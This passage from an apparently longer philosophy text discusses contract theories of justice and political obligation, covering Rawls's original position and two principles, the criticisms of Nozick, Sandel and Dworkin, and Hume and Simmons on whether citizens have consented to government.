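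He also points out that a gambling result is fair only if people really placed the bets. A man may not take £50 from a stranger just because he could have won it from her. This seems to be a problem for Rawls, because the parties in the original position are imaginary and never chose anything. His best answer is probably that bets can turn out in many ways, while the parties' reasoning is supposed to lead to one conclusion, which we can reach by following the argument ourselves. But then the imagined choice is more like a calculation than an event, and we should trust its result only as far as we trust the assumptions behind it.

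Rawls defends the conditions of the choice by a method he calls *reflective equilibrium*. We begin with conditions that seem reasonable and see which principles follow. We then compare these principles with our *considered judgments*, the moral judgments we make calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain. Rawls's examples are that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. If the principles and the judgments conflict, we can change either the conditions or the judgments, and we go back and forth until the principles match the judgments.

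Suppose Hannah begins with parties who know their own talents. She finds they would agree to leave severely disabled people with nothing, and she is much surer that this is wrong than that the parties should know their talents. So she extends the veil to hide their talents from them. The new principles conflict with her belief that a banker deserves every pound he earns. She thinks about why she believes it, decides she was mostly repeating what bankers say, and gives it up.

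Hannah's judgments constrain her choice of conditions, because she has to find one set that fits all of them at once. Adjusting the conditions therefore need not be cheating, even though Rawls says that he wants to define the original position so as to get "the desired solution". Scientists also adjust theories to fit observations, and sometimes reject an observation because it conflicts with a good theory.

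A more serious worry is that Hannah's brother might start from different convictions and reach a different equilibrium. Rawls leaves open whether everyone would reach the same one, and says that for the purposes of his book only the views of the reader and the author count. He answers the general complaint by saying that justification is always addressed to someone who disagrees, and has to start from something both sides accept. That is a fair account of how people persuade each other, but it also means that Rawls has little to offer someone who shares few of his convictions.

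### Talent and birth

Rawls hides the parties' talents from them as well as their wealth. Many readers find it harder to accept that talents should be hidden, and Rawls defends this by comparing several ways of running a market economy.

Suppose Kelly is a cleaner's daughter and Priya is a surgeon's daughter. They are equally clever and equally keen to become doctors. Joe finds all schoolwork hard. In the first society, the law lets anyone apply to medical school, but Priya goes to a much better school than Kelly and is four times as likely to get in. Rawls thinks it is plainly unjust for Kelly's prospects to depend on her parents' class.

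The second society has good schools for everyone and limits on inherited wealth, so Kelly has the same chance as Priya. Joe will still be poor, because the market pays little for what he can do. But he no more deserves his lack of talent than Kelly deserved her parents' poverty. Rawls concludes that if we object to one kind of luck, we should object to the other, since both are "arbitrary from a moral point of view".

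Rawls thinks the distribution of talent is neither just nor unjust, but how a society deals with it can be either. He proposes that gifted people may gain from their luck on terms that also help those who were less lucky. He does not conclude that everyone should earn the same or that society should hold back the gifted.

People often reply that Kelly deserves her salary because she worked for it. Rawls answers that even the willingness to make an effort depends on fortunate family and social circumstances. He still thinks she is entitled to her salary if the rules promised it to doctors and she did the training. But she could not have insisted beforehand on a pay scale that favoured people like her.

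Even if nobody deserves their talents, it does not follow that society may decide what people earn from them. I might not deserve my good eyesight, but nobody else has a claim on it. Rawls accepts that his remarks about luck are not strictly an argument for his principles, which must come from what the parties would choose. But he hides the parties' talents from them in large part because of this view of luck, so his theory still depends on it.

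### The two principles

Rawls argues that the parties would choose the following principles, given here in a paraphrase of his final version:

1. Everyone has an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties that all can have together.
2. Social and economic inequalities must meet two conditions:
   - (a) They must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, while leaving fair savings for later generations. This is the *difference principle*.
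   - (b) They must go with jobs and offices that are open to all under *fair equality of opportunity*.

The first principle takes priority over the second, and within the second, fair opportunity takes priority over the difference principle. All of them take priority over efficiency and increasing total benefits. Rawls calls this order *lexical* because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letters of two words matter only if their first letters are the same.

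Rawls adds rules for hard cases. A society may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty. A limit that applies to everyone must strengthen the whole system of liberties they share, and an unequal liberty must be acceptable to those who have less of it. An inequality of opportunity must increase the opportunities of those who have fewest, and an unusually high rate of saving must, on balance, lighten the burden on those who save. Rawls accepts that a society in very bad conditions may not yet be able to establish all the liberties, but it may restrict them only as far as necessary to reach the point where it can.

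The basic liberties include voting and standing for office, freedom of speech, assembly and conscience, personal property, and freedom from assault and arbitrary arrest. Suppose a small sect refuses to work on Wednesdays, and banning its worship would make everyone in the country, including the sect's members, £500 a year richer. The first principle forbids the ban, because money cannot make up for a loss of religious liberty. The state may restrict worship only to protect public order, and only on evidence everybody can recognise. The right to own factories and unlimited freedom of contract are not basic liberties, so a government may regulate both.

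The first of the two societies above violates fair opportunity, because Kelly and Priya have equal ability and ambition but very unequal chances. It would do so even if keeping cleaners' daughters out of medicine made everyone richer, including Kelly. Rawls thinks she would still have a complaint, because she would miss the satisfaction of doing skilled work well.

The difference principle applies once the liberties and opportunities are in place. Suppose a country has three groups of equal size and can choose among three economic systems, all with the same liberties and opportunities.

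| Yearly income | Unskilled workers | Skilled workers | Business owners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal pay** | £20,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| **Moderate inequality** | £28,000 | £36,000 | £50,000 | £38,000 |
| **Wide inequality** | £25,000 | £45,000 | £95,000 | £55,000 |

Moderate inequality satisfies the difference principle because it leaves the worst off with the most. Equal pay would leave the unskilled £8,000 worse off, perhaps because few people would train for difficult jobs or start businesses. Everybody has more under wide inequality than under equal pay, but compared with moderate inequality, the owners gain £45,000 while the people at the bottom lose £3,000. Wide inequality would be the right choice if the aim were to maximise average income. Philosophers disagree about whether people behind the veil would give up so much average income to protect the worst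 off.

Rawls does not think an ordinary welfare state satisfies his principles. It helps people after they fall into need, but it lets a few families own most of the wealth and so have far more political influence than everyone else. He prefers either a *property-owning democracy*, which spreads capital and education widely from the start, or a liberal form of socialism. He also says in the preface that the case for the difference principle will probably never be as strong as the case for equal liberty and fair opportunity.

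### Nozick: where did the goods come from?

Robert Nozick, Rawls's colleague at Harvard, attacked the difference principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought people are entitled to whatever they acquired without wronging anyone or received from someone who was entitled to it, and that past injustices call for repair. On this view, whether a distribution is just depends on how it arose, which a table of incomes does not show.

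Nozick asks us to imagine that everyone's share matches whatever principle of distribution we favour. A million basketball fans then each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends the season $250,000 richer. Shares no longer fit the principle, but every fan paid willingly with their own money. Nozick concludes that the state can maintain a pattern of distribution only by constantly interfering with people's choices. He also argues that the original position is biased from the outset, because its parties do not know who made what or who promised what to whom, and so will divide goods as if they had fallen from heaven.

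Rawls's principles apply to general rules about tax, inheritance and property, which people know in advance, so the state does not have to correct each transaction. If the rules take a third of Chamberlain's extra income, he is entitled to the rest, however rich it makes him. Rawls agrees that we cannot judge a distribution without knowing how it came about, but he thinks it must have come about under just institutions. Those institutions are needed continuously, because thousands of fair deals can together give Chamberlain's grandchildren far better chances than his fans' grandchildren.

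This is a good answer to the basketball example, which assumes that the fans' money was theirs to pass on free of tax, but it does not answer Locke's view that people can own things before institutions exist. If a farmer clears an unowned field and grows wheat on it, it is far from obvious that her right to the wheat depends on rules chosen by people who know nothing about her. Rawls's position seems more plausible for modern incomes, since a sports star's earnings depend on broadcasting law, policing and public transport. But he assumes that society may choose its property rules, and the veil cannot prove this because it depends on that assumption.

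### Sandel: who is doing the choosing?

In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), Michael Sandel objects to Rawls's choosers, who do not know their own religion, family, country or purpose. He argues that many people did not choose such attachments and could not put them aside and still be the same people. He thinks a person without them would have no character and no basis for choosing, and would be no freer.

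Rawls had already warned against reading the parties as portraits of human beings. He invented them to work out an argument, and once the veil lifts they may find that they love other people more than themselves. A juror can ignore what she read about the defendant in the newspaper and still be a Methodist or a mother. Similarly, Hannah can leave her religion out of an argument about taxes without imagining that she has none.

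That deals with part of the objection. But Rawls also says that free people do not see themselves as inevitably tied to their present aims and give first priority to being able to revise them. A devout woman who cannot imagine leaving her faith may not recognise herself in this description, and might reasonably ask why the rules of her society should rest on it.

A religious believer can agree that if she left her faith, she should keep her vote, her house and her freedom from arrest. In Rawls's state, apostasy is not a crime. To accept that, she has to think of herself as the same citizen whatever she believes, which is a much weaker claim than that her faith is no part of who she is. Rawls came to rely on this narrower idea of the self as citizen in his later work, although he denied that he had changed his theory to answer critics like Sandel.

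### From a theory of justice to terms that citizens can share

Rawls intended justice as fairness to cover only part of morality. He sets aside most of the virtues, and he says that even a contract theory of right conduct in general would leave out how people should treat animals and the rest of nature. His two principles apply to institutions, so they do not tell a woman how to divide her savings among needy friends. Scholars disagree about how far the principles apply within the family.

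In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls wanted to show that people in a just society would go on supporting it. Part of his argument was that acting justly expresses our nature as free and equal rational beings, an idea he took from Kant. But a society with freedom of conscience will contain Catholics, Muslims, utilitarians and atheists, and many of them will reject Kant's view of human nature. If the society's stability depended on citizens accepting that view, its own liberties would tend to undermine that stability.

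In a later article, *Justice As Fairness* (1985), Rawls proposed to apply "the principle of toleration to philosophy itself". He wanted a public conception of justice that was as independent as possible of disputed religious and philosophical doctrines. *Political Liberalism* (1993) develops this proposal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* describes the book's aim as showing how a society can stay united when its members have very different worldviews.

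Rawls's answer is an *overlapping consensus*, in which citizens support the same political principles for different reasons. A Catholic may defend religious freedom because forced faith is worthless, a utilitarian because persecution causes misery, and a Kantian because people should govern themselves. Rawls keeps the original position, but now uses it to work out what follows from ideas he finds in democratic culture, above all that citizens are free and equal and that society should be a fair system of cooperation.

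This makes the theory easier for religious citizens to accept, but the consensus still excludes anyone who denies that women or unbelievers are equal citizens. Rawls calls such views unreasonable and does not let them veto the terms, so the agreement is among people who already accept much of what he wants to defend.

Reasonable citizens can also disagree about justice itself, as Rawls and Nozick did about taxes. Rawls came to accept that several liberal theories of justice are reasonable and that the difference principle is not among the essentials of a constitution. A state that guaranteed the basic liberties and a decent minimum income could therefore be legitimate, even if it allowed larger inequalities than the principle permits.

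## Have citizens actually consented?

Locke's theory requires people to have actually agreed, unlike Rawls's. Since few people have ever agreed in words, anyone defending a theory like Locke's has to infer agreement from what people do.

### Socrates and the laws of Athens

In *The Speech of the Laws*, a passage from Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens questioning him as he considers escaping from prison. They remind him that any adult Athenian who dislikes the city may take his property and go wherever he likes. Anyone who stays has agreed "in deed" to obey the laws, unless he can convince them that they are wrong.

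The evidence that Socrates consented is unusually good. He had hardly left the city except on military service, he had children there, and at his trial he could have proposed exile but said he preferred death. Athenians also had to do more than stay in the city. Klosko (1991) explains in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation* that a young man could apply at 17 to join the roll of citizens, and could not bring a case to court unless he was on it.

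But the laws also tell Socrates that he is their child and slave, and not on equal terms with them. A slave has to obey whether or not he agreed, so this claim conflicts with the argument that Socrates must obey because he agreed, which requires that he was free to refuse.

### How governments began

The Scottish philosopher David Hume makes several arguments against consent theory in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), beginning with history. He concedes that the earliest governments must have begun with consent, since people are nearly equal in strength and one man could never subdue a multitude by his own strength. Hume is willing to call this an original contract, but he thinks it was a very loose one, in which nobody promised general obedience. A chieftain who had led his people in war would settle their quarrels by persuasion, and they found this so useful that obeying him became a habit.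 Hume adds that the agreement is so old, and so many changes of government have come since, that it can have no authority today.

Hume says that almost all the governments on record began in conquest or usurpation. A bold man with an army can rule a hundred times as many people as he has followers, because he stops his enemies from meeting and learning how many they are. Even his soldiers may want him gone, but none of them knows what the others want. In the revolution of 1688, which many of Hume's readers were proud of, the majority of an assembly of seven hundred changed the monarch for nearly ten million people. In Athens, he thinks, not even a tenth of the people who had to obey a law had voted on it, counting women, slaves and foreigners.

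These examples weaken Locke's theory less than Hume suggests. Locke already denies that ancestors can bind their descendants, so he could accept all the examples and conclude that such governments had no right to rule until their subjects agreed to them. Hume thinks this conclusion refutes the theory, because he recognises no higher standard in morals than general opinion, and people almost everywhere believe they owe obedience without having consented. But general opinion has been wrong before, for example about slavery. Hume himself calls consent "the best and most sacred" foundation a government can have, and objects only that governments have very seldom had it.

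### Can people consent without knowing it?

Hume also argues that people would know if they had consented. Most subjects think they owe their ruler obedience from birth, much as they owe their parents respect. Hume finds it strange that every adult should have made a promise that hardly anyone remembers. He concludes that people can consent tacitly only if they think the matter depends on their choice.

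That rule would be too strict for explicit promises. A woman who thinks she already has a duty to look after her father can still promise him that she will. The rule is more plausible for tacit consent, because silence has no meaning of its own. Someone who doesn't realise she has been asked a question isn't answering it by staying silent.

Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, defends the view that people consent by living in a country, even if they don't realise it, as long as they *should* have. He takes an example from Simmons, in which a man orders a meal without realising that restaurants charge for food. The man still has to pay unless he has a good excuse. Puryear thinks that educated adults have no such excuse for not realising that they consent by residence. They know that travellers submit to the laws of the countries they visit, and can easily infer that people who stay at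 home submit to the laws there.

A traveller in France may know that the police will arrest him if he steals, yet not think that their right to do so comes from his agreement. He probably thinks that French law applies to everyone in France, even people who were kidnapped and taken there. A diner who doesn't realise that ordering a meal means agreeing to pay for it has missed a convention that everyone around him understands. There is no such convention that living somewhere means agreeing to its laws, so it is hard to see why people are at fault if they don't think they have agreed.

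### The peasant and the ship

In his most famous argument, Hume asks whether a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has a free choice to leave his country. Hume says that claiming the peasant consents to his government by staying is like claiming that a man consents to obey a ship's captain by staying aboard, when others carried him on while he slept and he would drown if he left.

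The lack of a decent alternative cannot be the only problem here. Pomona College's *Hume on Consent* (2024) compares the ship with a passage from Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* in which a dangerously wounded man who promises to pay a surgeon must keep his promise, even though he had as little choice as the man on the ship. The philosopher Harry Beran uses similar cases to argue that a state could fairly tell its citizens to consent or leave. A patient who will die without treatment must follow the hospital rules he accepted on admission, and an innocent woman charged with murder must pay the lawyer she hired to avoid conviction.

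Klosko replies that the hospital did not make the patient ill, and the lawyer did not accuse the woman. If an agent of the hospital had infected the patient with a virus that only the hospital could cure, and the hospital then demanded half his income for life, his promise to pay would not bind him. Like a gunman, the hospital would have put him in danger to get the promise. A state that tells an eighteen-year-old to consent or go into exile also creates the problem it offers to solve.

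This is a good answer to Beran, but the ship raises another problem. If the captain had nothing to do with bringing the man aboard, and the man promised to work in return for his passage, the promise might well bind him. But in Hume's example, the man has promised nothing. He has only stayed aboard, and since he would have drowned otherwise, we can't infer from his staying what he agrees to.

Puryear accepts that people who stay only because they cannot leave have not consented by staying. He guesses that they make up less than a tenth of the United States population, and that most people stay because they want to. He compares those who want to stay to the man in Locke's example who wakes up in a locked room with a friend he has been longing to see, and stays willingly even though he could not have left.

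Suppose a man stays in a room for the sake of his friend, and the owner then charges him £50 for the night. He can truthfully say that he wanted to be there but never agreed to pay. Puryear says he is claiming only that most residents willingly remain, not that they willingly accept the state's authority. In one of his examples, though, staying does commit people to paying. The host of a party announces that anyone who stays past ten o'clock agrees to help pay for the cleaning, and a guest who hears this loses track of time. She probably does have to pay, but she could easily have gone home at ten, and nobody doubts that the host may set rules for his own house. Residents have had no such announcement, and most of them would have to give up a great deal to leave.

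### Would a promise help?

Hume's remaining argument would apply even if everybody had promised to obey. He thinks some duties, such as caring for one's children, come from natural feeling, while others exist because society needs them. Respecting property is a duty of the second kind, since people's natural feelings often lead them to take what belongs to others, and they learn from experience that society would collapse if everyone did so. Hume thinks we should obey the government for the same reason, because society could not survive otherwise. The consent theorist says instead that we should obey because we promised to. But Hume thinks the only good reason to keep promises is also that society needs us to. Since that is already a reason to obey the government, the promise adds nothing.

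If Hume is right about promises, nobody can insist that only a promise could create a duty to obey. Locke would disagree, because he thinks promises bind people even when they share no society. But even if Locke is wrong, society's need for government does not explain why someone should obey one government rather than another. A promise, by contrast, settles who owes what to whom. Society needs people to keep their promises, but only Ruth has to drive her neighbour to the airport, because only Ruth said she would.

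Hume admits that it is often very hard to say whom we should obey. He usually answers that we should obey the present ruler if that ruler's family has long governed, even if the first of them stole the crown. He compares this to land, all of which he thinks has passed through fraud or injustice at some time. This is a sensible way to avoid civil war, but it gives people who have always objected to their rulers little reason to think they owe those rulers anything.

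### What makes silence count as agreement

Simmons thinks tacit consent is quite common outside politics. In his example, the chairman of a company tells the board that its next meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks. The members have now agreed to come on Tuesday, because the situation met five conditions:

- They were awake and knew that the chairman was asking for their agreement.
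- They had a reasonable time to object and knew how to do it.
- They could tell when that time was over.
- Objecting was reasonably easy. It would not have been if company tradition required a perfect back handspring.
- Objecting would not have cost them too much. Feeling nervous about the chairman does not prevent consent, but the threat of prison does.

Simmons also holds that people must intend to consent, although he later allows exceptions like the restaurant case. Puryear describes another from a port terminal in Barbados, where he read a sign stating that anyone who entered consented to inspection. He went in because he wanted to reach the town, not because he wanted to consent. He seems right that he still consented. But he knew from the sign what entering would mean, so the case does not support the claim that residents consent without being given any notice.

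The table applies these conditions to the acts that philosophers most often call consent.

| | Does the person know it counts as consent? | Can she refuse? | Is the cost bearable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Living in the country** | Usually not | Only by emigrating | Often not |
| **Voting** | Usually not | She can abstain, but still has to obey | Abstaining costs little and changes nothing |
| **Benefiting from police and defence** | Usually not | Only by emigrating | Often not |
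| **Swearing an oath to become a citizen** | Yes | Yes | Usually, if she can stay as a foreign resident |

A government could make sure people know that staying counts as consent by giving every eighteen-year-old a formal choice between staying and leaving. The American philosopher Joseph Tussman thought people who then stayed would have consented, because an unpleasant alternative does not make a choice involuntary. Simmons answers that even if the state paid for the journey, people could not take their homes, families and friends with them. That is true of most people, although someone with money and relatives abroad might well be able to refuse by leaving.

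Consent also requires a real choice, or a ruler could claim that anyone had consented. Hume imagines a usurper who keeps such firm order for a dozen years that nobody dares to complain, until the old king returns to cheering crowds. The people lived under both men, so if residence is consent, they consented to the usurper too. Simmons warns against concluding that nobody can consent to a government he hates. Consent is an act, and a person may dislike what he has agreed to. The usurper lacked consent because his subjects had no chance to refuse him.

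The political theorist John Plamenatz argued that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins. Simmons replies that many people vote without any thought of consenting. They may approve of a candidate, but approval is an attitude and does not bind them. An election also gives voters no way to reject the state itself. Prisoners who vote on which of two guards will be in charge have not agreed to be in prison. Davis might have a better case, since he looks for consent in seeking the vote rather than in casting it. A state could make this work by telling people that registering means accepting its authority and by leaving those who do not register free from it, but no state is likely to do that.

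Naturalised citizens have generally consented. They know what the oath means, they say it aloud, and many of them could have gone on living in the country without it. Officials and soldiers who freely swear allegiance have also consented, but conscripts who would go to prison if they refused have not. Hume says that a foreigner who settles in a country knowing its laws comes closest to real tacit consent, but he adds that rulers expect less loyalty from foreigners than from natives. If consent were the only source of political obligation, rulers should expect more from foreigners.

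### Could a state make refusal possible?

Some consent theorists accept most of this and want to change the state so that more people can consent. It could, for example, invite people to take an oath at eighteen and let only those who took it vote, stand for office or serve on juries. Klosko points out that the state would still have to decide what to do about those who refused. He thinks it could fairly threaten to withdraw the benefits it provides, since this would only leave people where they would be without the state. But a navy cannot defend everyone on the coast except one family. The state could tell the police to ignore that family's calls, but the family would then have to defend itself, and Klosko thinks the state would have to limit the family's means of self-defence to an unacceptable degree.

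Beran also proposed a right to secede. *Is there a liberal right to secede from a liberal state?* explains that he thinks only a person's own consent can settle whether she belongs to a state. Drawing on Beran, Pavlović's *Plebiscitary Theory of Secession* describes how dissatisfied citizens could hold a referendum and secede. This answers the objection about emigration, because they could reject the state and keep their homes. However, if 60% of a region votes to secede, the other 40% end up in a new state they voted against. They could secede in turn if they all lived in one valley, but a single dissenter in a block of flats could not.

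### Fair play

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggested in 1955 that people can owe obedience without having agreed to it. If some people restrict their freedom by following the rules of a joint scheme, those who benefit from it owe them the same restraint. Rawls developed this *principle of fair play* in a 1964 essay, adding that the scheme must be just and that people must have accepted its benefits.

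Simmons imagines a neighbourhood with polluted water that votes to dig a well. Jones votes against it and refuses to pay, but once the well is working, he takes water from it every night. He has not consented, even tacitly, since he has announced that he never will, yet he still seems to owe his neighbours a share of the cost.

The principle can also explain why cheating is wrong even when it does no harm. Hume has trouble explaining this, since society will survive one person's unpaid taxes. Suppose a town bans evening lawn-watering to keep up its water pressure, although half the residents could water without lowering it. Simmons thinks someone who secretly waters her lawn still treats the others unfairly.

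Nozick objects with an example about a public-address system. Your 364 adult neighbours set up loudspeakers and assign everyone, including you, one day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. You sometimes open your window to listen and have enjoyed some of the broadcasts. After 138 days, your turn comes. Nozick thinks you have no duty to give up the day, since you might have preferred neither the broadcasts nor the day of work.

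He seems right about that, but unlike Jones, you did not go out of your way to get the benefits. You could have avoided them only by staying indoors with the windows shut. Simmons calls such benefits "open", and thinks you accept them only if you take them willingly, believe they are worth what you must do in return, and understand that they come from other people's cooperation.

Most of what governments provide, such as defence and the rule of law, is open in this sense. Simmons thinks few citizens have accepted it, because many consider their taxes too high and many think of public services as something they buy from the government. His point about high taxes seems weak, since few people who complain about them would give up the police and courts to get their money back. His second point is more convincing, because a person who thinks she has already paid for a service will not see it as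 a favour from her fellow citizens that she has to return.

Klosko, in *Fixed Content of Political Obligations*, bases the duty instead on public goods that people cannot do without. On this view, it matters little whether anyone has accepted these goods, because nearly everyone needs protection from invasion and violence, whereas nobody needs a neighbour's funny stories. This is probably the best form of the principle. It gives people a reason to pay for an army and a police force, but much less reason to pay for an opera house. It also gives up what made consent attractive, because a person can owe her share in a scheme she never chose to join.

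### If few have consented

Simmons concludes that most citizens of most states have no political obligations, a position called *philosophical anarchism*, and that governments normally have no right to command those citizens or to punish them for disobedience. But this does not mean that people may do as they like, or that they should overthrow the government. An American on holiday in Britain has good reasons not to steal and to drive on the left, although he is not British. Simmons thinks he has the same sort of reasons to obey the law at home. Some governments are also much better than others, and a state can be justified, in Simmons's sense, without being legitimate.

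Philosophical anarchism is therefore less radical than it sounds when applied to murder and traffic laws, but it makes a bigger difference to taxes. Suppose Alice could hide £500 from the tax office without anyone noticing. Simmons thinks people have a duty to support just governments when they can do so without much burden, so if her government is just, she has a reason to pay. But she might support just government equally well by sending the £500 to Denmark's government. She may have other reasons to pay at home, for example if her town's hospital is short of money, but she has no special duty to pay just because the government is hers.

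People who find this hard to accept can look for a duty that does not depend on consent. By the time of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls no longer applied fair play to citizens generally, and relied instead on a natural duty to support just institutions. Simmons objects that this duty, too, would apply equally to just institutions abroad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers are no closer to agreeing on a solution than they were in the time of Hobbes and Locke. A contract theorist can also argue from an agreement that people would make, rather than one they have made.

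## Does an agreement no one made count for anything?

When Will's housemates put his name on the cleaning rota without asking him, they told him that he would have agreed. Most modern contract theorists argue in roughly this way, although they ask what people would agree to in conditions far removed from real life. In *The Original Position* (1973), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin grants for the sake of argument that Rawls's parties would choose his two principles, but asks why that should matter to anyone else.

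An actual contract is in itself a reason to enforce its terms. If a shopkeeper agrees to sell a bicycle for £200 and then realises she could have got £300, her agreement is still a strong reason to hold her to the price. Dworkin argues that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker version of an actual one.

### The short deck and the unconscious patient

Suppose Max and Nell are playing poker and find mid-hand that the deck is a card short. Nell wants to throw the hand in, but Max refuses because he knows he is about to win. Nell says he would certainly have agreed to throw it in if they had discussed the matter before they started. She is probably right, but Max is not breaking any agreement. Dworkin thinks she is only pointing out that her solution is so plainly fair that nobody without a stake in the hand would object. If Max could show that it was unfair,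 he would have no other argument to answer.

The fact that a person would have agreed to a rule is not always evidence that the rule is fair. Max might have accepted Nell's rule only because he badly wanted a game and she would not play without it. Dworkin thinks such an agreement would have bound Max if he had made it. Since Max did not, he can say he was lucky that Nell never brought up the rule.

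Dworkin accepts that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. Suppose a doctor gives a transfusion to a man who is unconscious and bleeding, because there is every reason to think he would consent if awake. Later the man condemns the doctor, perhaps because he has converted to a religion that forbids transfusions. The doctor can reply that he did what the man would have wanted at the time, so the man lost nothing by being unable to answer. Dworkin thinks this case doesn't help Rawls, because Rawls applies his principles to people whose circumstances are very different from those in which they would have agreed. Two later philosophers, David Enoch and David Estlund, have tried to show that hypothetical consent can have a force of its own.

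### The painting and the horse

Suppose Nell owns a painting and, not knowing its value, would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday she learns that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make her sell it for $100 on Wednesday, even if she was lucky that nobody made her an offer on Monday. Dworkin thinks Rawls would be making the same mistake as that court if he argued that people who know who they are must accept the terms they would have chosen without that knowledge.

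A defender of Rawls could drop the appeal to consent and say that the two principles are in everyone's interest. Dworkin replies that this could mean two things. A choice is in a person's *antecedent interest* if it is her best bet given what she knows when she makes it, and in her *actual interest* if it turns out best for her.

Suppose Nell can bet £10 at 4 to 1 on a horse with a 30% chance of winning, so she would either win £40 or lose £10. The bet gains £5 on average, so it is in her antecedent interest if she cares only about the money. If the horse loses, it was in her actual interest to keep her £10. If the horse stumbles at the first turn and its chance of winning drops to 5%, the same bet would lose £7.50 on average, so it would no longer be in her antecedent interest.

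Rawls's principles cannot be in everyone's actual interest. In the earlier example of three economic systems, the difference principle selects moderate inequality. Under wide inequality, skilled workers would have £9,000 a year more and business owners £45,000 more, so two-thirds of the population would be better off without the principle. At most, it is in their antecedent interest, meaning their interest behind the veil, where they do not know which group they belong to. Dworkin compares a gambler who holds a betting ticket on an outsider. Before the race he would gladly have sold it for twice what he paid, but that does not entitle anyone to take it from him at that price when the horse is about to win.

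### Dworkin's dilemma

A follower of Rawls will say that Nell and the gambler are entitled to profit from what they know, but a business owner is not entitled to use her knowledge of her own advantages when she chooses the rules of her society. If the veil hides only facts that nobody ought to rely on, we can ignore those facts when we ask what is in her interest.

Dworkin replies that Rawls could have made an argument like this but actually made a different one. He could have let the parties know all about themselves, ruled out plainly unfair principles such as privileges for named people, and then shown that his two principles were in everyone's interest. Instead, he made the parties ignorant, and their ignorance changes what it is rational for them to want. They are cautious because they might turn out to be anyone, whereas a gifted person who knew about her gifts might well prefer a society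 with bigger prizes. Dworkin therefore presents Rawls with a dilemma about any less cautious principle that she might prefer:

- If the principle is so obviously unfair that we can exclude it at the start, its unfairness is a complete argument against it, and the imagined choice does no work.
- If it is not obviously unfair, the veil does more than exclude unfair options. It gives the parties different interests from those of actual people, so their choice does not show what is in actual people's interest.

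The dilemma is a serious problem for an argument from self-interest. But it seems to leave out principles whose unfairness isn't obvious. A woman may be sure that nobody should choose the rules of society to suit their own talents, but not know what this implies about taxes. Thinking about what people would choose if they did not know their talents might help her find out.

### Conditions we already accept

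Rawls's own answer is similar. He says the conditions he sets for the imagined agreement are "ones that we do in fact accept" or could be persuaded to accept. He treats the original position as a way to sum up these conditions and work out their consequences. He even says we could replace every claim about what the parties would choose with one about what we would conclude by reasoning carefully under certain restrictions. He keeps the story of the parties because it is shorter and more suggestive.

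Rawls later called the original position a *device of representation*, meaning that each of its features stands for a moral conviction. The parties have equal standing because citizens are equals. They do not know their own wealth, because being rich is no reason to propose a principle that favours the rich, or to expect others to accept one.

If a business owner objects to her taxes, then, Rawls tells her that she already accepts certain limits on what counts as a good reason and that his principles follow from them, not that she would have agreed to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if the original position captures her deepest convictions about justice, she is committed to the result whether or not she accepts it. To reject the result, she has to show that one of the conditions is wrong, that Rawls has left out something important, or that his principles do not follow.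 She might say, for example, that the parties ought to know who produced what. Objections like these are the right things to argue about, rather than whether she consented.

### The right behind the contract

Dworkin says the original position strikes him, as it does many people, as a proper way to think about justice, and he spends the second half of his article trying to explain why. He concludes that the contract is a halfway point in a longer argument, in which a deeper theory explains why we should use a contract and the contract then leads to the two principles.

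A contract normally gives each party a veto because it requires everyone to agree. Dworkin asks what sort of political theory would have a use for this veto.

| What the theory treats as basic | Dworkin's example | Why let each person veto the terms? |
|---|---|---|
| **A goal** | Utilitarianism | No reason, because the right terms are whichever best serve the goal, even if some people would refuse them |
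| **A duty** | Kant's categorical imperatives | No reason, because people must do their duty whether or not it suits them |
| **A right** | Tom Paine's theory of revolution | People are entitled to protect certain interests, so it matters which terms they would refuse |

Dworkin concludes that Rawls's deeper theory must start from a right. To identify it, he looks at what the parties know about their own aims. Hobbes's people put survival above everything, which would suit a theory based on a right to life. Rawls's parties do not know their particular aims, so the basic right must be more abstract.

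Dworkin infers that Rawls's theory rests on a right to "equal concern and respect" in the design and running of political institutions, because the veil of ignorance ensures that nobody can get better terms by being different from anyone else. The theory cannot rest on a right to liberty in general, because the parties may turn out to have interests that they can protect only by restricting other people. It cannot rest on a right to particular liberties such as free speech either, because the parties choose those for the sake of other things. People have the right to equal concern and respect simply as human beings who can make plans and act justly. The parties do not choose this right, because it entitles them to take part in the choice.

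People can agree on this right and still disagree about almost everything else. One person may think equal concern requires giving jobs to the best candidates, another that it requires equal incomes, and a third that it requires whatever raises average well-being. Dworkin sees the original position as a way to test such views. He thinks institutions fail to show equal concern when the powerful people who run them care more about some kinds of people than others. Someone in the original position does not know her own class or ideals, so she cannot favour people who share them.

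This gives the business owner a better reason to accept Rawls's principles: rules designed to suit people like her would show less concern for everyone else. But a follower of Nozick could reply that the state respects people equally by letting each of them keep what others freely pay them. A person could believe this without any bias towards the rich, and a poor person might believe it too. The veil excludes this belief even if it is unbiased, because the parties choose based on how well they might do, not on what anyone is entitled to. So the original position already favours one view of what equal respect requires.

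Rawls called Dworkin's interpretation ingenious but preferred to say that his own theory starts from democratic ideals of citizenship and cooperation, not from a right. On both accounts, though, the principles get their authority from moral ideas that the parties never agreed to.

### What does the device add?

If moral ideas justify the principles of justice, perhaps we should argue from those ideas directly. Dworkin raises this doubt when discussing reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgments until they fit. If Rawls's two principles already fit our convictions, it is unclear what the original position can add.

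The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the agreement to the rules of inference in a mathematical proof. Just as we need those rules to get from axioms to a theorem, we need the agreement to connect our convictions about fairness to principles of justice. The comparison is helpful, but rules of logic lead everyone from the same axioms to the same theorem. Rawls at first hoped for an argument as strict as geometry, but later accepted that the parties have to weigh many considerations and use their judgment, so two careful people might start from the same conditions and reach different principles.

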